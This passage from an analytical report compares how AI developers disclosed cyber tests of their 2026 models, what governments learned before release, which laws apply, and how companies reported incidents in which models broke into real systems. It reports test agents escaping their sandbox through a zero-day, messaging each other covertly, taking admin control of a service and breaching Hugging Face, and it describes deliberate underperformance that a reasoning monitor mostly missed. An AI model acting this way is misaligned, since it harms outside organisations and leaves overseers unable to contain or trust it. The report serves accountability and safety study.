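This section compares other developers' disclosures with Anthropic's cards for its two newest Mythos models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day the model launched. The second card followed in November, and the blogger Zvi reviews it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He also reviewed Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon. For Google, the table covers Gemini 3 Pro because Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework report on that model, *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, explains how the company ran its cyber tests.

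| | Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 3 Pro | Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | With release, September and November 2026 | With release, 3 September 2026; a short notice four weeks earlier | November 2025, the month of release | With release, July 2026 |
| Main cyber tests | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench, Binary Exploitation Benchmark | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench, Irregular's tests, two internal sets | Two sets of hacking challenges made with an outside firm | Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitGym, Irregular's tests |
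| Example of a score | 341 of 869 ExploitGym tasks (5.2) | 99.2% on SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 new ones | 59.0% on CyberGym, one attempt |
| Settings | Which version of the model each section tested | Harness, attempts and limits for most tests | Attempts and tools | Attempts, time limits, three versions of the model |
| Comparison models | Rivals' scores mostly taken from their developers | OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier Gemini models | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
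| Outside testers | UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design (5.2) | Irregular, with its scores and a finding against the model | Unnamed specialists | Irregular and Charlemagne Labs, as makers of tests |
| Cyber decision | Tier 2 not reached (5.2) | Critical reached | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | High not ruled out before safeguards |
| Corrections | Dated logs in the cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Six log entries in September, none changing a cyber score | Google may update the card | No log in the table of contents |

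xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is about an older model, so it isn't in the table. xAI published it on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It has sections on misuse and loss of control, and a separate one on cybersecurity with xAI's methods and results. The Grok model that came second in Booz Allen's September ranking was a later one, Grok-4.5.

OpenAI's cyber chapter is especially useful because the company reports evidence that casts doubt on its own scores. In one ExploitBench task, Astra received the patch for a 2023 flaw in Chrome's V8 engine but failed to exploit the flaw. It then recalled a different V8 flaw, published in 2024, and used that one to run its own code. This example shows contamination much more clearly than a general warning that the training data may have contained old flaws.

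The card also explains how much OpenAI's experts steered Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, which *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's shorter account, did not make clear. The experts could step in only for safety and to check results, and could not offer ideas or direct the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents.

Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the real product. At their request, Astra adapted its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The operating-system exploit took less than 12 hours. The experts made a small contribution by catching the wrong build, but Astra did the rest itself. The evidence for its Critical rating is therefore stronger than *Path to Astra* alone suggests.

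OpenAI also includes Irregular's finding that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, which counts against the rating. According to the card, part of that finding rests on only seven challenges, Irregular's "Elite" group. A model with an independent 25% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about 13% of the time.

### The same test under different limits

Meta publishes rivals' scores alongside its own more consistently than the other companies do. Its summary table lists ExploitGym scores of 0.8% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 14.8% for GPT-5.5. The detailed section shows that Muse Spark 1.1 had four hours, while GPT-5.5 had two. Meta's model solved only two more tasks with the extra time, and readers can see the mismatch because Meta published the task counts and time limits.

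Time limits matter much more for stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 216 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 293 in six, an increase of 8.9 percentage points. Mythos 5.2 solved 341 tasks (39.2%), and OpenAI reported 48.5% for its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber the same month. The 9.3-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber is only slightly larger than Sol's gain from four extra hours.

This is the most direct comparison available between Anthropic's newest Mythos model and a current OpenAI model. OpenAI's model scored higher, but the gap is small enough that different test conditions could explain it. For example, OpenAI limited tokens but not time when it tested Astra on ExploitGym. Anthropic's score does show progress since the spring, when Mythos Preview solved 157 of a slightly larger set of 898 tasks.

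### Would Astra be Critical at another company?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists its members' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). xAI isn't on the list. Most of the thresholds reflect concerns that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and that it could complete an attack without human help.

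The companies share these concerns but have not agreed on definitions. Several describe the help a model gives with words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. They also have limited agreement on best practice in security, so "well protected" can mean different things. The companies' tests had little in common either. In the Forum's partial list of benchmarks that members cite, only SWE-bench Verified, a general programming test, appears for all three of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

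GPT-6 Astra is a good case for testing how closely the ratings correspond, because a lot of evidence about it is public, including its browser and operating-system exploits and its takeover of UK AISI's Zero Energy network.

Google's cyber level depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause. For one type of attack, the expected yearly harm is

*N* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the share that succeed and *L* is the average loss from a success. Suppose that 50 groups a year attempt an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage, and 4% succeed. The expected harm is $2 billion. A model that raises the success rate to 6% adds $1 billion, and so does one that leaves the rate unchanged but attracts 25 more groups.

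Astra's tests are mostly evidence about *p*, and only under laboratory conditions. They don't measure how many more people would attempt an attack, or how many attacks a security team would stop. Google's definition doesn't specify whether an extra $1 billion is harm "at severe scale". Astra would almost certainly cross Google's alert threshold, since the much weaker Gemini 3 Pro did. It could well reach the critical level too, but Google's experts could reasonably disagree.

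Meta would almost certainly rate Astra at least High, the precautionary rating it gave Muse Spark 1.1. Astra took 41 hours to complete its browser exploit, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how long people would have taken, so readers can't tell whether the flaws meet the standard of a month of expert work in Meta's zero-day scenario.

It is less clear whether Meta would rate Astra Critical. Astra might qualify because continued development alone could be dangerous, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development out of a similar concern. Its release probably wouldn't meet the criterion of creating a unique danger that safeguards can't reduce, because Anthropic has models with similar skills and OpenAI considers its own safeguards sufficient for release.

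Meta's definitions have also changed. In the version the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January, the target was a company network protected to best-practice standards, for example with every patch installed and a second login step. In the current version, the network needs only typical security. Zero Energy lacked patches from September onwards, so Astra's success there might not meet the January standard but could meet this part of the current one. Meta could therefore rate the same model differently under the two versions.

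Anthropic's Tier 2 requires persistence, but OpenAI's Critical level does not. A Tier 2 model must be able to "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". Persistence means keeping access to a system, for example after a restart or while defenders try to remove the intruder. Astra succeeded in only about half of Irregular's evasion tests, and no published test has put it against a security team. It could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of Critical and still fall short of Tier 2.

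Mythos 5.2 could likewise meet OpenAI's definition of Critical even if Anthropic is right that it has not reached Tier 2. Zvi criticises Anthropic for not making clear what result would have changed its decision. The criticism applies to the other companies too. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires success in "many" hardened systems without giving a number.

Developers can set different standards for the same label. At Microsoft, a model is Critical if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in identifying and exploiting major vulnerabilities. A model could do this without being able to attack a hardened system by itself, so a Critical model at Microsoft might be only High at OpenAI.

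### Late and missing cards

Missing and late documents were a more obvious problem in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. Both companies used their own labels to justify making a model available without the document, but these labels don't change how much the model helps an attacker.

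xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a date about six weeks later, 20 August. That is the date of the last update, so it doesn't prove that xAI had published nothing before.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what seven developers had published about dangerous-capability tests. It looked at the level of detail, the number of tests, whether the results included human and AI baselines, and whether the company had rated the model under its safety framework. For tests on biological and chemical weapons, it found a high level of detail for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, a moderate level for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no tests for the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. Those grades don't show how well the companies documented cyber tests.

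The cyber section of the Future of Life Institute's November edition has more specific criteria. The institute checked whether a developer described the test environment and tools, gave baselines for comparison, and reported quantitative results. It also recorded which skills the tests covered. Google's tests ranged from undergraduate-level to professional-level hacking challenges.

Companies score well on these criteria by disclosing information, but the criteria can't establish whether a company chose good tests or interpreted them correctly. OpenAI's card for Astra and Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 both contain the information the institute looked for in November, so the criteria would barely distinguish them now. Grading in 2026 would be more useful if it covered whether developers test under matching conditions and whether outsiders can repeat the results.

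The largest developers now usually publish safety documents at launch. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was providing more essential information than in earlier cards, including on training data and intended uses. It summarises its safety test results in the cards and gives the full results in separate reports, but its safety page still had no report for Gemini 3.1 Pro five months after that model's release. The law also now requires some publication, and Anthropic has a compliance framework covering California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice.

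Developers have also become more open about mistakes. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic (2026) removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. Two days after release, it corrected charts in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". Such a mix-up could be serious in a cyber test, because Fable has safeguards that block work Mythos will do.

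### Models that few people can use

Anthropic published a full card for Mythos Preview even though it was withholding the model from the public. OpenAI, by contrast, published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, 27 days before releasing Astra and the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model.

OpenAI said it was sharing the news because the public and security specialists should know about a possible shift in capability. The notice defined Critical and listed new controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also promised testing by government agencies and selected safety organisations. The notice named no benchmark and gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI's concern was justified. Even so, defenders got almost four weeks more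 warning than if OpenAI had waited for the system card.

Anthropic also publishes some information about models it has not released. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and has a section on unreleased models. The public version is redacted and includes an explanation of the redactions. Zvi notes that the card for Mythos 5.2 includes a general capability score for a newer internal model.

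The version outsiders test may also be more capable than the one the company releases. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the final one. If an early version is also better at hacking, the final model's card could understate what staff can already use. Zvi's account gives no evidence that this happened with Mythos 5.2's hacking ability.

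Some threshold decisions appear outside the safety documents. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its threshold for AI research, a decision it based on what it expected from future models. The disclosure was in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the US. That threshold does not cover cyber capability, but someone who read only the system card would have missed the decision.

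Models for vetted users, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, don't always get their own model card. A card for the general model can't show how much specialised training adds, which defenders need to know when deciding whether to apply for access.

### How much should developers keep secret?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system that Astra attacked, or explain how the exploits worked, because users might still be running unpatched versions. It also withheld details of Sandbox Bench, an internal test of 22 targets similar to software that OpenAI uses. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so publishing the details would have shown attackers which software they could exploit.

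The argument also applies to safeguards, because an attacker who knows what a monitoring system looks for can search for ways around it. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra partly on an internal report containing information that could help attackers, and published only a summary. Meta says that fully disclosing its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse would weaken them.

Critics object that secrecy leaves readers with claims they can't verify. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, notes that the evidence most important to a release decision may stay inside the company. In his review of Gemini 3, Zvi asked why Google didn't name its outside testers. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

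The critics' case is stronger for some details than for others. An exploit for an unpatched product should stay secret until users have had time to install a fix. But a developer can publish the number of attempts, the time limit, the token budget and the number of failures without helping an attacker much, and it can usually name its testers. These are also the details readers need most to compare companies, as the ExploitGym scores show.

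According to an Anthropic statement reported by Help Net Security, a security firm found that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. This could be important evidence of a lead over other developers, but the statement omits the names of the firm and the other models, the budgets, and the number of bugs the other models found that Mythos missed. Anthropic could have supplied these details without identifying any vulnerabilities.

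Outside testers can check some of the secret evidence on the public's behalf if they have enough access and time. UK AISI tested how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests on tasks in which the model uses tools. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. OpenAI published these limitations in the card, so readers can judge how much to rely on the institute's findings.

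Even full access to the test records might not be enough if a model deliberately performed badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it held back in its cyber tests, where it scored very well. The problem is more serious for tests that a developer uses to show that a model is below a threshold. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

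## What do governments learn before a model is released?

Anthropic says it briefed US officials on Claude Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company received it. Less is publicly known about what governments learned before the release of most later models, especially those of Google, Meta and xAI. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's newest models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, although developers do not need a licence to release an AI model in the United States.

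News reports often conflate three kinds of contact between governments and AI developers before a release. In a briefing, a company tells officials what its model can do, and they have to take its word for it. With testing access, a government body runs the model and measures its capabilities itself. With a power to delay, a government can stop or restrict a release against the company's wishes. A government body can have one of these without another: UK AISI can test a model thoroughly but has no power to block or delay its release, and a company may brief an agency that never gets to use the model.

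### Anthropic's briefings and the June shutdown

In April, an Anthropic official said that the company had briefed senior people across the US government on everything Mythos Preview could do, including attacks, before any external release. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) names two of the bodies involved: CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI models, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and services such as power and water.

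Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not say whether it had also briefed the Pentagon, with which it was in a dispute over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that about a week later, co-founder Jack Clark publicly confirmed that the administration knew about the model. These accounts all come from Anthropic, and none gives the date of the first briefing, so they show that officials heard about the model early but not how much warning they had.

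Despite the briefing, CISA still couldn't use Mythos Preview two weeks after the announcement, though some other agencies could, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA had access by June, but an official told Defense One (2026) that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not set clear rules for using the model.

UK AISI received early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so it could check Anthropic's claims against its own tests. The institute published results the same month.

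The US government's strongest intervention came after a release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an export control directive on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, though Anthropic understood that it involved a way to bypass the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

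Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was not restored until a few days later, although it had more safeguards. The department evidently cared about who could use a model as well as what it would refuse to do. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic offered the US government expanded early access to end the dispute.

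Britain then lost pre-release access for a time. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, before the 1 September launch, although similar US organisations received it early, according to a Financial Times report cited by ITPro. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among US companies. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

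The institute had recently published a critical account of how Mythos 5 behaved in its tests, but no public evidence connects that account with Anthropic's decision. The break was short, since UK AISI was among the outside testers of Mythos 5.2 in November. Still, the episode shows that the institute's position is weak, because it depends on companies' consent, which they can withhold for one model and give for the next.

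### OpenAI and the White House

We found no public record of a US briefing before GPT-5.5's release. One may still have taken place, because companies and agencies seldom announce such meetings, and the same applies to the other gaps below. UK AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, but that date doesn't show what officials knew before the release.

There is much more evidence for GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners. An unnamed source told Axios that the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities, and that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown. The source also said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios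 called the request the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed reluctantly, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of proposed customers and received feedback, but did not learn how officials made their decisions. The wider release followed on 9 July, two weeks after the Axios report.

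In July, CNBC reported that the partner lists for both companies' restricted models would now need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* presents both accounts, and each may be accurate in its own terms. As far as anyone has said, OpenAI broke no law by offering GPT-5.6 to a customer the White House disliked. But it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's models with a single letter, so the government's feedback worked much like approval.

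OpenAI promised in its August notice that government agencies would test GPT-6 Astra and that it would recommend security controls to outside testers. Its 1 September announcement of the model's Critical rating doesn't mention governments. A spokesperson for Britain's Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested Astra before its public release. Neither OpenAI post names the US agencies that took part.

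We found no public record of a briefing or of government testing before the release of GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model from November. This gap matters more than the one for GPT-5.5 because GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google said on 21 July that it had made Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber available to the US government before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The statement covers only access, not which agency tested the model or what it found. No similar statement has turned up for Gemini 4 Argon, a much more capable model.

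xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, but no public record shows that officials received a briefing on any particular Grok model or tested one before release. Meta has even less on record. CAISI's May announcement did not name it, and no briefing on Muse Spark or Muse Spark 1.1 has turned up. Meta did attend a White House meeting on 4 August about a new framework for testing models, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its attendance shows that the company was in contact with officials about the rules, but not that they had seen its models.

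### How government testing works

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta does not take part, although Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major US frontier developer now did.

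Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the tests can take place in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress.

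UK AISI's arrangements are also voluntary. The table compares them with CAISI's:

| Developer | Agreement with CAISI | Arrangement with UK AISI | Recent models with their own published UK AISI cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration | Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | August 2024, since renegotiated | Voluntary collaboration | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
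| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Research partnership, extended in December 2025 | None found |
| xAI | May 2026 | None found | None found |
| Meta | None found | None found | None found |

The blanks in the last column could mean that UK AISI did not test these developers' models, or that it tested them and kept the results private. Anthropic and OpenAI have the oldest agreements, which may partly explain why most public results are about their models.

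Testers usually get an early checkpoint. For example, AISI has described its work on a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, and it examined an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Early access gives officials more warning, but the released model may perform quite differently from the checkpoint, as Mythos Preview did.

Time also limits what governments can learn. Suppose a testing body gets a model for 30 days, or 720 hours. GPT-6 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy, took 42.6 hours, so the body could complete about 17 such runs one after another, and more in parallel. A month is therefore plenty of time to run an existing test but far too short to build a new one, since Zero Energy took five months to build. If a model saturates a government's existing tests, officials will probably learn only that it is at least as good as the last model that did so.

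UK AISI and CAISI have become less open about American models in their joint publications. In late 2024 they issued joint pre-deployment evaluations of a Claude 3.5 Sonnet update and of OpenAI's o1, naming both. Their joint report of July 2026 is about a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and refers to that model's strongest competitors only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The two bodies had evidently tested those models, but readers can't match the scores to companies from the text.

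In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported doubts about whether CAISI could still share its findings with the public. Its report on Kimi K3 shows that it could still publish some findings. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and assessing it fits the administration's interest in competition with China, so the report is weak evidence that CAISI could publish an unflattering result about an American model.

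UK AISI has been willing to criticise the companies it relies on. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, it published simulations in which the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks. Customers would have benefited from knowing this at launch. But if the institute had published before the release, it might have lost early access to the next model, which lets it report problems while the developer can still fix them.

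### The unpublished US framework

The executive order behind the White House meeting, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dates from 2 June. It directed agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber skill and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

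Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order counts the period from that planned release, not from public release as some accounts say. For a model like Mythos Preview, the government would get access before the companies in Project Glasswing. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would also meet the terms. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

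The order also has the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. It expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This limits what officials can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws, such as the export controls they used ten days later.

Agencies finished the framework by the order's August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House told companies that it would not publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold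 fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that companies absent from the meeting may not volunteer for a process they know little about.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. It also objects that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, assess the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Having the centres assess the standards would take extra time, but many of them already have secure facilities and work with the agencies concerned.

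I think secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions, which developers could train on, than for the review procedure. Publishing how long a review takes, who may see the model and how a company qualifies as a partner would not help anyone write an exploit.

### What the law requires

Several binding rules now exist alongside these voluntary arrangements. Most require a developer to report at release or after something has gone wrong, so they give governments limited early warning.

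| Rule | What it covers on cyber | What the government gets | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight that could cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions |
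| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Offensive cyber capability, one of four risks the code singles out | Notice of very large models; a full safety report by release from companies that signed the code; reports of serious incidents | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Severe harm from frontier models | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | The company's safety framework |

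SB 53's definition of a cyber risk covers a model that carries out an attack more or less by itself, so a model that makes a human attacker far more effective could fall outside it. OpenAI's and Google's own thresholds both cover that kind of help. One provision of the law can alert officials before a release. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. A company that used a powerful unreleased model for its own work might have to mention it in these summaries, which are exempt from public records requests.

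The EU's rules can also give early notice. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but not how good it is at hacking. The fuller safety report is due by release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code of practice in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still obey the EU's AI Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

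The Commission's powers to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent out requests for information that month. It can also fine a developer and has explicit legal power to order it, if necessary, to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The US had to use export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose.

The White House accord of 29 September adds little to what governments learn before a model is released. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

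General laws may also apply. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that its conduct before the attack on Hugging Face may have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. Such laws can be used to punish a company afterwards, but they don't require it to tell anyone about a model in advance.

### Did OpenAI break California's law?

The first public test of SB 53 on cyber risk concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in that category. Days after OpenAI released it in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law (Fortune, 2026).

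SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework, rather than a list of safeguards set by the law, and bans misleading statements about compliance. The allegation therefore depends on what OpenAI promised in its framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required protections to stop a model with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its skills. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before the release.

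OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals over long periods without supervision. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex.

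That clarification helps OpenAI less than it might seem, because it appeared in the report that came with the model, and outsiders could not learn of this reading before the release it justified. But the ambiguity also makes a violation hard to prove, and SB 53 excuses reasonable statements about compliance made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can bring a case under the law, and no ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex has turned up, so the allegation is unproven.

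The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law. A developer that promises only "appropriate" safeguards takes much less legal risk than one that makes precise promises, which the attorney general can enforce. California can correct this only by setting some minimum standards or by interpreting unclear wording against the developer.

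## How did the developers disclose attacks by their models on real systems?

In 2026, models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests. OpenAI publicly took responsibility for an attack on the AI company Hugging Face a day after linking it to its models, but took at least four weeks to tell the Australian government about another break-in. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them. Google knew about three cases for roughly seven weeks and confirmed them only after a newspaper asked.

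| Developer and target | Attack | Who noticed first | Developer knew | Victim or government heard | Public heard | Press report first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government | No |
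| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July (one could not be reached) | 30 July | No |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | Anthropic | August | By 9 September | 9 September | No |
| Meta | No date found | No account found | Probably late July | No date found | 5 August | Not established |
| Google: three companies | May | Irregular told Google | Late July | No date found | 18 September | Yes, the Wall Street Journal |

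The Medicare dates are Australian. In the United States it was still 18 June when the agent got in.

The time between an attack and its disclosure includes the time a developer takes to learn of the attack and the time it then takes to make it public. Slow discovery is a failure of monitoring. Google's break-ins stayed secret for about four months, but Google apparently didn't know about them for more than half of that time. The delay after a developer learns of an attack is a better indication of its willingness to disclose. That delay was one day for Hugging Face, six days for Anthropic's first three cases and at least 43 days for the Medicare portal.

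### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

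On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were misbehaving inside its own network. Staff found login credentials for Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them. OpenAI then realised that the two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly, but Hugging Face had already made it public and called the police, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had noticed.

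The agents were taking ExploitGym and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they used a zero-day in an internal service to reach the internet, where they found exposed credentials of Hugging Face users. They eventually ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the same internal service to communicate and to move around the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service and shut it down. It fixed the flaws it knew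 about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again a day later.

These missed signals are the main criticism in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' messages meant, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The decision of 27 June, which is public only because OpenAI chose to publish it, looks worse than any delay in disclosure because it came two weeks before the attack.

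### One disclosure led to the next

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The review began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500). Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had noticed the incidents earlier.

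All three incidents happened in tests run with the security firm Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. When Claude found real systems, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

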